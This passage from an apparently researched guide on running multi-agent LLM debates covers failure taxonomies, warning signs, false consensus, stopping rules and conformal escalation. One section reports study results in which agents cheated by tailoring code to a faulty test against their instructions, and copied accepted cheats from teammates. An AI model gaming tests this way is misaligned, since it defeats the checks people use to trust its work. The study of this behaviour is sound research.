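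The number of rounds is a poor warning sign on its own, because studies disagree about the effect of longer debates. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), with 50 difficult science questions, accuracy rose mostly between the first and fourth rounds and then levelled off. *L-MAD* found that accuracy on legal questions gradually declined as rounds were added, and suggests that the agents over-criticised valid reasoning. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) used a more generous measure, how often at least one agent in the group had the right answer. For a group of Ministral agents, this went from 57.0% to 59.3% and then down to 53.0% over three rounds, so the last round lost correct answers the group already had. For Llama agents, it rose slightly throughout.

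Some apparent derailments are technical faults. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) describes debates in which the transcript filled the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can handle. The agents then returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on one set of science questions with a window of about 16,000 tokens (word fragments), and 82% with 131,000. A script can easily count empty replies, and it should do so before anyone looks for a subtler explanation.

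The best evidence on accumulating edits comes from single models rather than debates. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost only 3–6% of the content after two edits, but had corrupted an average of 25% after 20. The damage came from "sparse but severe" errors rather than gradual changes in wording.

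In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but 48% and 64% after 20, so an early check would not have predicted the later scores. Checking whether two versions were broadly similar wouldn't have worked well either. General similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in the study's own scores, which came from a separate program for each type of document. When agents share a draft, a facilitator should therefore keep the original and check the parts that matter, such as sums, dates and conditions.

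### The October 2026 taxonomy of failures

The experts in the drift study had no successful debates for comparison. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) included successful debates and had a much larger sample. Groups of three to seven agents, running on open-weight models, worked on 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial, ethical and coding problems. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had gone beyond one round. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the labelling of what went wrong in these, and a debate could receive several labels. On a sample of 200, its labels matched human annotators' labels fairly well.

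The table gives the number of failed debates in each category. The last two columns compare failed debates with 500 successful ones on the six kinds of task that did not involve coding.

| Category | Failed debates (of 3,211) | Share of failed debates, non-coding | Share of successful debates, non-coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery: the group does not repair an error or keep a correction | 3,046 | 94% | 37% |
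| Consensus: the group settles on an answer badly | 2,677 | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination: roles, moderator or procedure cause trouble | 1,702 | 53% | 14% |
| Evidence: agents misuse sources or tools | 1,430 | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning: agents misread the task or infer wrongly | 1,390 | 35% | 35% |
| Communication: agents do not share or challenge points | 456 | 18% | 35% |

Mistakes in reasoning and in the use of evidence were about as common in successful debates as in failed ones, and 91% of successful debates contained at least one error. The largest difference was in what Pitre, Hou and colleagues call persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep their original misreading after someone has corrected it. This appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. A facilitator who stepped in at every mistake would interrupt many debates that were going to succeed, so it seems better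 to watch whether agents respond to corrections.

The method itself produces some of this contrast. The labelling model was given the outcome of the failed debates but not of the others, and a group that ends up wrong has almost by definition failed to recover. The large gaps are probably real, but their exact size means little.

In 1,379 failed debates (43%), a moderator, supervisor or final selection step chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error. Premature agreement, which needs different checks, appeared in 1,913. Sycophancy, meaning that an agent openly deferred to another, appeared in only one failed debate, but agents that copy a majority for no good reason would mostly fall under other labels.

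Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents had just read one another's first answers. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that 59% of collapses in their debates began at this point, which they call the first round because they number the private answers as round zero. Misreadings of the question and unsupported assumptions were relatively easy for groups to correct later, but wrong framings and unresolved disagreements usually lasted to the end.

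### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also go off course by copying a teammate's bad practice, even when their instructions forbid it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions to report an impossible task and not to write code tailored to the test. In the team experiments, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

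Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents can start cheating without a planted example. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 working without it in teams with an empty record. An operator could easily write such a sentence as a neutral description of the procedure.

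Rejecting a cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of 172 (34%) still cheated. Reversing an earlier acceptance also did little. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, and 68% of the time when the record also showed that an audit had overturned the decision and penalised the cheater.

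Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, and the cheat also shows them how, since it is the only passing code they can see. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the agents can still see the method.

Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than after. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

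The effect varied by problem and model. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents that each saw six neighbours' code, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after one planted cheat. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems, so it is uncertain how readily a habit such as citing clauses without reading them would spread through an ordinary debate.

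Still, the results are a reason not to rely on correcting bad work after everyone has read it. Where the design allows, a facilitator should check each contribution before passing it on. If a bad one has already gone out, the operator can rewind to before it appeared or hand the task to fresh agents. Both seem safer than marking it "rejected", though Vaid did not test removing bad contributions. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) found that hiding probable errors from the previous round improved agents' reasoning, which is encouraging, but those errors were honest mistakes rather than cheating.

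### Signs that a facilitator can watch live

Pitre, Hou and colleagues tested whether a program could predict trouble one round ahead. They used 304 debates, half of which had ended correctly, and trained a statistical model on the agents' answers and stated confidence, but not the text of their messages.

The program's accuracy depended on the type of problem. For disagreements that the group would never properly resolve, it caught 70% of cases and 52% of its warnings were correct, a small gain over the 45% that would have been correct if it had warned about every debate. It did better when an agent had answered "unknown" and the group was about to carry on without dealing with the gap, catching 74% of cases with 88% of its warnings correct. A simple rule that warns whenever an agent answers "unknown" caught 92% of these cases, but only 74% of its warnings were correct. The rule is easier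 to run and explain, so it is probably the better starting point.

Disagreement in the first answers is a sign that the result might change, but it doesn't show whether the change will be for the better. Li and colleagues found that, among debates that started with a correct majority, early disagreement distinguished the ones that would collapse from the rest quite well. But it also preceded corrections, and a facilitator doesn't know whether the majority is correct.

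Other measures look at how agents influence one another. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, defined four:

- Engagement is how far agents move between rounds, weighted by the quality of their reasons.
- Responsiveness is how often they move towards the rest of the group.
- Influence asymmetry is high when most of the movement follows one agent.
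- Balance is high when disagreement narrows gradually, and low when it vanishes at once or keeps reversing.

In a test of the measures, deliberately making agents dogmatic worsened the engagement score by 81%, and making one agent dominate worsened the asymmetry score by 83%. On exam questions, each measure correlated moderately with correctness, between 0.46 and 0.55. Among debates that began with a wrong majority, 74% of those with high scores reached the correct answer, compared with 40% of those with low scores.

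These scores can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, but they require a language model to rate the agents' reasons, and the tests used models from the GPT-4o generation. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues calculated them over whole debates, so the scores may be less reliable partway through. An agent that is right and keeps its position would also lower the engagement score.

The tone of a discussion is much less informative. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had small committees, mostly of GPT-5.6 models, discuss opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Under friendly instructions, 71–96% of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet in every set-up, an agent's first and last choices matched in more than 90% of comparisons. Stated confidence is no more informative than tone. In the debates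 that Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied, it rose more when the final answer was wrong than when it was right.

Message length might be a weak sign that a discussion has gone off course. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) found that incorrect answers were consistently longer than correct ones and could dominate the transcript, but it tested a small model on mathematical problems.

Once a warning sign appears, the facilitator may want to know which agent caused the trouble. Asking the agents to work it out together is a mistake, according to *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had to identify the source of failures in their own systems. When each agent assessed the record independently and voted in private, the group did better than a single outside model in all nine comparisons. But agents that read one another's assessments before voting tended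 to blame the same agent, often the wrong one.

The table lists the main signs. The signs about repetition, unrequested edits and rule-breaking are inferences from the studies above, and nobody seems to have tested them as real-time warnings in debates.

| Warning sign | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty or cut-off replies | A transcript too long for the model | Any derailment in which the agents still write full answers |
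| An agent answers "unknown" | A gap in the evidence that the group may pass over | Confident mistakes |
| First answers differ | Debates whose result may change | The direction of the change, and errors that all the agents share |
| An agent switches to a new answer and back again | Circling with unstable answers | Circling in which the answers stay the same |
| A round adds no new reason or source | Circling, and the risk of needless edits | New arguments that are wrong |
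| Nobody answers a correction | A wrong framing that is likely to persist | Errors that no agent has noticed |
| A judge model flags a change of answer | Some harmful changes | 43% of real cases in the DRIFTJudge test, where 85% of alarms were also false |
| A draft changes in places nobody asked to change | Accumulating edits | Errors that were in the original |
| Most movement follows one agent | Domination | Whether that agent is right |
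| Work passes a check by breaking a rule | A bad practice, ideally before others see it | Bad practices that no rule covers |
| Hostile tone or low stated confidence | Mostly the effect of the instructions | Most real changes of position, and confident errors |

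## Telling real agreement from false agreement and deciding when to stop

Exchanges between agents often end when the agents agree. Suppose A, B and C all conclude that the company may cancel its late order. They may each have checked the contract and found the same thing, or B may have dropped its objection about the missing written notice because the other two never answered it. The vote is unanimous either way, so a facilitator needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart, and a stopping rule that doesn't rest on the vote alone.

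### Human groups can talk without converging

Groups of people are often thought to talk one another into agreement, or into more extreme versions of their existing views. Deliberative polls can test this because they survey participants before and after discussion. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, analysed 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

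They placed every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with the opposite extremes at either end, and measured three possible distortions:

- Homogenisation is the fall in the standard deviation of a group's attitudes, which measures how spread out they are.
- Polarisation is the movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale.
- Domination is the movement of the group's average towards the starting position of its socially advantaged members (men, the better educated, the better off, or people who were all three).

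| Distortion | Average size | Share of pairs showing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7–48.5% |

A negative size means the opposite happened on average. All these effects are tiny. In a group of 20 with widely spread opinions, two people each moving 0.1 towards the middle would produce more homogenisation than the average group showed. The participants changed their minds by about 0.2 each on average, but their changes did not add up to any of the three patterns.

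Luskin and colleagues credit the design of the polls, in which nobody asks the groups for a decision, moderators discourage shows of hands, and organisers randomly assign a random sample of people to groups. This is plausible, but the study did not compare polls with other designs. Discouraging shows of hands also seems to conflict with the Geneva experiment on foreigners' voting rights, where the groups that opened with declared positions conformed least. Timing may explain the difference, because the Geneva students declared their positions before any discussion, while a show of hands halfway through reveals a majority that people can join.

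A typical AI debate lacks most of these protections. The agents see one another's answers after every round, and the exchange often continues until the answers match. The reassuring results from deliberative polls therefore don't apply to it.

### How often agents agree on a wrong answer

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer 4,158 multiple-choice exam questions in eight subjects. The models answered separately and then debated for three rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. This rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

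On the other 2,195 questions, the agents agreed from the start, and only 117 (about 5%) ended in wrong consensus. Part of this gap must exist because agents are more likely to disagree about hard questions. Even so, three matching private answers give a facilitator much better evidence that the answer is correct than three answers that came to match during the debate. A program that saves only the final round doesn't record which kind of agreement occurred.

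In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the wrong consensus came from the debate itself, which Wang and colleagues did not test. They gave the same questions to two kinds of group. In the debate groups, three copies of a model read one another's answers. In the "reflection" groups, each copy saw only its own previous answer and had as many turns to reconsider as the copies in the debates.

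After three rounds, debate had produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection did for every model tested, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.6 for Gemma-4-E4B and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Debate raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points over a simple majority vote on the first answers. When three agents started split two to one and ended unanimous, they chose the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases, so the first vote would often have given the same result for less money.

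Batra and colleagues also ran debates of twelve rounds on 600 questions. By the end, 94–99% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. To show what this does to the value of a vote, they calculated the number of "effective independent voters" in a group of three:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors. The group has three effective voters if the agents err independently (*ρ* = 0), 1.5 if *ρ* is 0.5, and one if the agents are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on initially disputed questions, the debating group had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, which implies a correlation of at least 0.9. The reflecting group had 1.70 to 2.10. A unanimous vote after a long debate is therefore little more evidence than one agent's opinion.

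An agent's explanation of why it changed its answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents after they had read the others' messages but before they had written any reasoning, and made them answer immediately. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answer in a debate, 65% already gave the new answer when interrupted, compared with 22% of those that changed during reflection. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. Many of the reasons in the transcript were therefore written after the decision. Arguments still had an effect, since the other agents' reasoning moved Qwen about twice as much as their answers alone did.

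These models were small, and each group was made up of copies of one model, which is where Okawa's theory predicts the strongest shared bias. Larger models may do better. In the study of collapses described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever moved from a correct majority to a wrong one. But wrong consensus is broader than collapse, because it also includes groups whose majority was wrong from the start.

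### Agents that give in but keep their premise

An agent that joins the majority may still be working from the premise of its old answer. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" To answer "Madrid", a model must first identify the country as Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The agent first answered alone, and Ni and Zou kept only the cases it got right. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the agent answered again.

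Ni and Zou looked for the missing step inside the model at the point where the agent began its second answer. They used the "Jacobian lens", a technique that translates a model's internal state into the words it is poised to produce. Their score is how often "Spain" ranked among the 100 most likely words or word fragments, out of more than 100,000, minus the same figure for an unrelated country. A score of 0 means that Spain was no more detectable than the unrelated country, and the maximum is 1.

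They also repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score of agents that gave in, visible | Score of agents that gave in, hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

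Some agents that answered "Rome" were therefore still computing "Spain". Ni and Zou avoid calling this a belief. Artificially strengthening the signal for the original country brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases in one Qwen model and up to 19% in the other, compared with 8–9% when the signal for an unrelated country was strengthened. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

A facilitator can make little direct use of the internal signal. Reading it requires access to the model's inner workings, which closed models don't provide. It also offers no advantage for voting. When copies of each model debated freely, the answers that Ni and Zou read from inside the agents were no more accurate in the first round than the answers the agents stated.

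The effect of hiding an agent's first answer is more useful, because every operator decides what goes into the transcript. Three of the four models gave in more often when they couldn't see what they had said before, and for Qwen3.5-4B the difference was very large. This favours leaving an agent's earlier answers in view. But in the experiment the agent was always right at first and the others were always wrong, so anything that made agents stick to their answers looked good. An agent that starts out wrong would presumably stick to its answer too. Llama also gave in less often when its earlier answers were hidden, so operators should test this on their own models.

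### What drops out on the way to a consensus

Agents can also agree while losing the facts that made the question difficult. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background of each issue into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change the judgement. They distributed the facts among agents with opposing starting positions. The issues were 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which human annotators had disagreed, and 1,044 contested questions from the news. After each round, a judge model checked which facts still appeared in at least one agent's message.

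After three rounds in which every agent read every other agent's messages, GPT-4.1 groups retained 47% of the critical facts on the moral questions and 32% on the news questions. Gemini 3 groups retained 77% and 65%, and Qwen 3.5 groups 78% and 72%. Discussion caused most of the loss, at least for GPT-4.1. On the news questions, its agents lost 68% of the critical facts in discussion, but only 19% over three rounds without contact.

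The surviving facts tended to be the more general ones. GPT-5 judged that they would have given a misleading picture of the issue in 65% of the moral cases and 58% of the news cases. The agents' positions also moved closer together, often towards the answer the model gave when asked the same yes-or-no question directly. The final majority matched that answer in 59–76% of cases, depending on the model, topic and layout of the group.

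Wan and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but saved few facts. The other remedy was mixing model families, and a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 60% of the critical news facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but the three models retained an average of 56% when each worked only with its own copies, so most of the improvement may come from including two models that drop fewer facts.

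Some of this loss is normal summarising, and a fact that disappears from the agents' last messages is still in the transcript. As a precaution, a script could keep a list of critical facts outside the discussion and show the reader which ones the final answer leaves out. Wan and colleagues suggest such a shared evidence ledger but did not test one. In the contract case, "no written notice on file" would stay on the list even if B stopped mentioning it.

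### When the minority is right

Overruling the majority whenever one agent dissents is risky, even if majorities are often wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,754 debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 686 ended in a two-to-one split. The lone agent was right in 175 of these (25.5%). Always siding with it would have corrected those 175 answers but, by their count, replaced 511 correct answers with wrong ones.

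They then trained a small statistical program to recognise the 175 cases from the debate record. It used 22 features, such as whether the lone agent had kept its position, whether it had brought in new arguments, and how often the other agents had endorsed each side's reasoning. It used the endorsement counts most. An external model, GPT-4o, supplied eight of the features by rating the quality of the arguments, but the program still worked reasonably well without those eight.

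The program overruled the majority 48 times and was right 39 times. This raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible ten. It did best on arithmetic problems, where all 11 of its overrides were correct, and made seven of its nine mistakes on science and technology questions. The 1.7-point gain is probably optimistic, because He and colleagues tuned the program's caution separately for each of the six question sets, using some of the same results that they reported. With one setting for all six, the gain was 1.1 points.

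Asking GPT-4o to read the debates and decide was worse than doing nothing. It made 70 correct overrides and 94 wrong ones, which lowered the score by 1.4 points. He et al. think the judge tended to miss the same errors as the debaters. A newer model might do better, but a facilitator who plans to use an AI judge this way should first check how well it does on questions with known answers.

For most operators, a split vote is a better reason to review the question than to side with the minority. Overriding the majority improves accuracy only if the minority is more likely to be right, and in this study that was uncommon even among the disputed questions. The lone agent was also right much more often on some topics than others, in 47% of splits on commonsense questions but only 14% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

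### Fixed rounds, unanimity and stability

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance. According to *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), an influential early study of AI debate used two rounds, and later ones mostly used three to five. Over 70% of Delphi studies also run for a preset number of rounds, according to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*. Only 23% of the 287 studies reviewed in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* stopped because the panel had reached consensus.

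Setting a fixed number of rounds wastes some on easy questions, but it stops anyone from prolonging a discussion until it produces the answer they want. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* recommends setting the stopping conditions before collecting any data for a similar reason. With agents, the number should probably be small, because they become less independent and have fewer facts to draw on as the discussion goes on.

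Stopping as soon as everyone agrees is faster. In Wang and colleagues' debates, the models usually all agreed in their first or second set of answers. When the program stopped there, its answers were right 95% of the time in mathematics but only 68% in law, and the rule provides no way to detect this difference.

Delphi researchers also use a third rule, stability, meaning that answers have stopped changing between rounds. Stability and agreement can occur separately. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, ran a three-round Delphi in which 12 students rated eight statements about teamwork. For one statement, the share who disagreed fell from 42% to 20% to zero. Everyone agreed by the last round, but opinions had changed so much that another round might have changed them again. For another statement, 8% disagreed and 17%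 had no opinion at the end, almost the same as in the round before. The group was still divided on that statement, and more rounds would probably not have changed this.

Stopping when ratings stabilise suits a facilitator who doesn't want to push people into agreement. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) used this rule with a panel of privacy experts. The panel stopped after the third round, when a Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed no significant change in the ratings from the previous round. The organisers checked for consensus only after that. The panel agreed with ten of the eleven remaining statements and agreed that it was unsure about the other, which proposed a numerical threshold for privacy risk. A rule that required a yes or a no could have hidden this shared uncertainty.

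Significance tests don't work for small groups of agents, though. With three agents, the smallest two-sided *p*-value the Wilcoxon test can produce is 0.25, even if all three change their answers in the same direction, so the test would always indicate stability. At least six agents must change their answers before the *p*-value can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

*Development of a Core Set of Nursing-Sensitive Patient Outcomes* required the median rating to stay the same and the spread not to widen, a rule that needs no test. This rule can still miss changes, because if one agent switches from yes to no and another does the opposite, the group's totals stay the same. With agents, it is easy to compare each one's answer with its previous answer. A sensible rule for the contract debate would be to stop when no agent has changed its answer or added a new reason for a full round.

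A stopping rule can require both agreement and stability. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* required 80% agreement and no significant change since the previous round, with a limit of three rounds. This protects against a temporary majority but not against a wrong consensus, which was very stable in Batra and colleagues' long debates.

Several recent systems let software decide when to stop a debate. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions align after each round, and a statistical test determines when the score is conclusive. According to the paper, this controls computing costs but does not improve the answer. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) uses entropy to measure how spread out the agents' positions are. Entropy is zero when all the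 agents hold one position and highest when they split evenly, so stopping at a low value still means stopping when the agents mostly agree.

Choosing a good moment to stop may also achieve little by itself. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model both to stop the debate and to pick the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B agents, it scored 67.2% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The score was 62.4% when the model chose only the stopping point and a majority vote picked the answer, and 63.6% when the model picked the answer after a fixed three rounds.

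### Conformal sets: act or escalate

An operator cannot tell from any of these rules whether it is safe to act on the answer. Wang and colleagues addressed this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to identify which answers to a new case are plausible. If only one answer is plausible, the system acts on it. If several are plausible, the system escalates the case to a person and provides the list. If none is plausible, the case goes to a full manual review.

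Suppose the company has nine past contract disputes whose outcomes it knows. It runs the same three agents on each one for the same number of rounds, and every agent gives a probability for "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". The program then works through four steps:

1. **Average the probabilities.** If the agents gave the correct answer 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 0.80.

2. **Score each past case.** The score is 1 minus the average probability of the correct answer, so this case scores 0.20. High scores mean that the agents did badly. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.

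3. **Find the cut-off.** The company wants the correct answer to be among the survivors at least 80% of the time. With *n* past cases, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1) × 0.80, rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.80 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65. An answer therefore survives if its own score is at most 0.65, which means an average probability of at least 0.35.

4. **Apply it to the new case.** If the averages are 0.80 for yes, 0.13 for no and 0.07 for cannot tell, only yes survives and the system acts. If they are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, both yes and no survive and a person decides.

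The last result can occur even if every agent's first choice is yes. If three agents each rate yes only slightly above no, their vote is unanimous, but the conformal rule still escalates it.

The 80% figure holds because, if the new case is the same sort of case as the nine old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to land in any of ten positions among them. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, so the correct answer survives. This is true even if the agents are bad at estimating probabilities, but the cut-off then becomes more lenient and more answers survive.

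The guarantee holds on average over similar cases, not for each case. Suppose the correct answer always survives for the 90% of a company's questions that are easy, but only half the time for the 10% that are hard. The overall survival rate is then 95%, which meets a 95% target despite the poor results on hard questions. The guarantee also does not mean that a sole surviving answer is right 95% of the time.

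It also depends on conditions that an operator can easily break. The old and new cases must be comparable, and changing a model or its instructions means scoring the past cases again. For a 95% target, the company needs at least 19 past cases before the method can rule anything out, and many more for a stable cut-off. The operator must also choose the round in advance, and the guarantee no longer applies if the program instead stops at the first round with a single survivor. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) offers a rule for stopping at any round, based on comparing the debate so far with similar past debates, but its guarantee requires further assumptions about how alike those debates are.

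Wang and colleagues tested the fixed-round version on their exam questions with a 95% target. The table shows how often the agents were unanimous after the last round but the system would still have escalated the case because more than one answer survived.

| Subject | Wrong consensus escalated | Correct consensus escalated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
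| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

The method caught about 480 of the 586 wrong consensuses, but it also sent about 1,100 correct ones to a person. About 4% of the unanimous answers it left alone were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers. The improvement varied by field. In law, nearly everything went to a person, and an average of seven answers remained, too many for a useful shortlist. In mathematics, the method missed most of the wrong consensuses because the agents were accurate enough for it to meet its target without catching them.

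A much simpler rule, acting only when the top answer's average probability reached 95%, did almost as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and escalated 26.8% of the correct ones. An operator without past cases could start with a threshold like this, though only past cases can show whether 95% is the right level for their work. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and its list of answers not ruled out, which is most useful when a question has more than two or three possible answers.

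### Questions of value

Conformal sets and error rates require a question with a correct answer, such as "Did the goods arrive after the contractual date?" The question "Should the company cancel if this could bankrupt the supplier?" may not have one, and no set of past cases can supply a cut-off for it. On such questions, the danger is that a unanimous answer hides real disagreement among people. For example, human annotators had disagreed about every moral dilemma that Wan and colleagues used, yet the agents still moved toward agreement.

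A facilitator should therefore not treat disagreement on a question of value as a sign that the deliberation is unfinished. Deliberative polls don't require agreement. Reports of Delphi research often give prominence to consensus, but *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) notes that consensus is not the technique's aim. Stability is a better stopping rule than unanimity here because it lets the exchange end with the group still divided.

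Along with the vote, the report should give the best case for each position, the facts it depends on, and any objection that nobody answered. These reasons are more useful than the vote because a two-to-one split among agents doesn't show how people would divide, particularly when the agents tend to drift towards their model's default answer. Instructing agents to disagree is a poor substitute for reporting these reasons, since the stubborn agents in Wan and colleagues' experiment kept their positions but did not retain many more of the facts.

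Many practical questions mix fact and value, and it helps to separate the two on the agenda. In the contract case, the agents can first settle the delivery date and the notice requirement, and escalate if more than one answer remains plausible. They can then discuss whether cancelling is wise, and stop when a round brings no new reason. If B still thinks the lost goodwill would cost more than the order is worth, the company should see that argument in full, even if A and C outvoted B.

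## Choosing the moment to step in

Before a stopping rule ends an exchange, a facilitator who sees a problem must choose whether to speak immediately, wait a round or say nothing. Suppose B has pointed out that there is no written notice in the contract file, and A and C have continued without replying. A reminder might keep the point from being overlooked. But A may be about to answer it anyway, and an unneeded reminder could lead the agents to think B must be right.

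### Advice before and during a discussion

Groups of people seem to use advice better once they have started work. In *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure?*, Fisher (2017) ran two laboratory experiments in which some groups got advice before their discussion and others got it partway through. According to a BlueSky Education press release, *Interrupting discussions improves decision-making*, 124 groups of three made two decisions about opening a fictitious gourmet restaurant and had to pool what each member knew to find the best choices. Groups advised partway through talked longer, spent less time on which option each member preferred, and shared more of the critical information. In the first experiment, they also made better decisions. In the second, which covered a shorter period, the timing improved decisions indirectly, by leading groups to value the advice more.

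The exact moment of the interruption had no significant effect in either experiment. Timing within a discussion may still matter, because the 124 groups were spread over two experiments and several conditions, which could have been too few in each to detect a modest effect.

An earlier experiment points to the midpoint. Larsen's *The Second Half* summarises a 1998 study by Anita Woolley of 30 three-person teams. Some teams got help with personal relations and others with resources, obstacles and strategy, either near the start or halfway through. Those that got the task-focused help at the midpoint produced twice as much as the rest. The doubling is a rough figure, because each of the four combinations of content and timing had at most about eight teams on average. The teams also rated their own productivity about equally, whatever they had achieved, so asking them whether they needed help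 would not have identified the ones that did.

In *Leading Teams When the Time is Right*, Wageman, Fisher and Hackman (2009) use Connie Gersick's observations of project teams, which lasted from a few days to several months, to explain why the midpoint is a good time to intervene. Each team adopted an approach at the start and kept to it until halfway to its deadline, when nearly all of them dropped old habits and looked for new ideas. Wageman and colleagues therefore recommend motivating a team at its launch, reviewing its strategy at the midpoint and drawing lessons at the end. They advise against discussing strategy at the launch. Hackman once tried to get teams to do this in an experiment and found it nearly impossible, because members needed some experience of the task first.

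Other moments are unpredictable, such as when a team gets stuck or spends too long on something trivial. Acting at once may stop the problem from growing. If the leader waits, they learn more about the problem and give the team a chance to correct itself, but they risk letting it become too large to fix.

The midpoint theory conflicts with Fisher's results, although Fisher is one of its proponents. If teams are most open to advice halfway through, the exact moment should have mattered in the restaurant experiments. Woolley's study doesn't resolve the conflict because it compared only the start with the midpoint, and intervening a quarter or three-quarters of the way through might have worked just as well. The results may differ because a team with a deadline weeks away has time to settle into a routine and abandon it, while three strangers in a laboratory probably don't.

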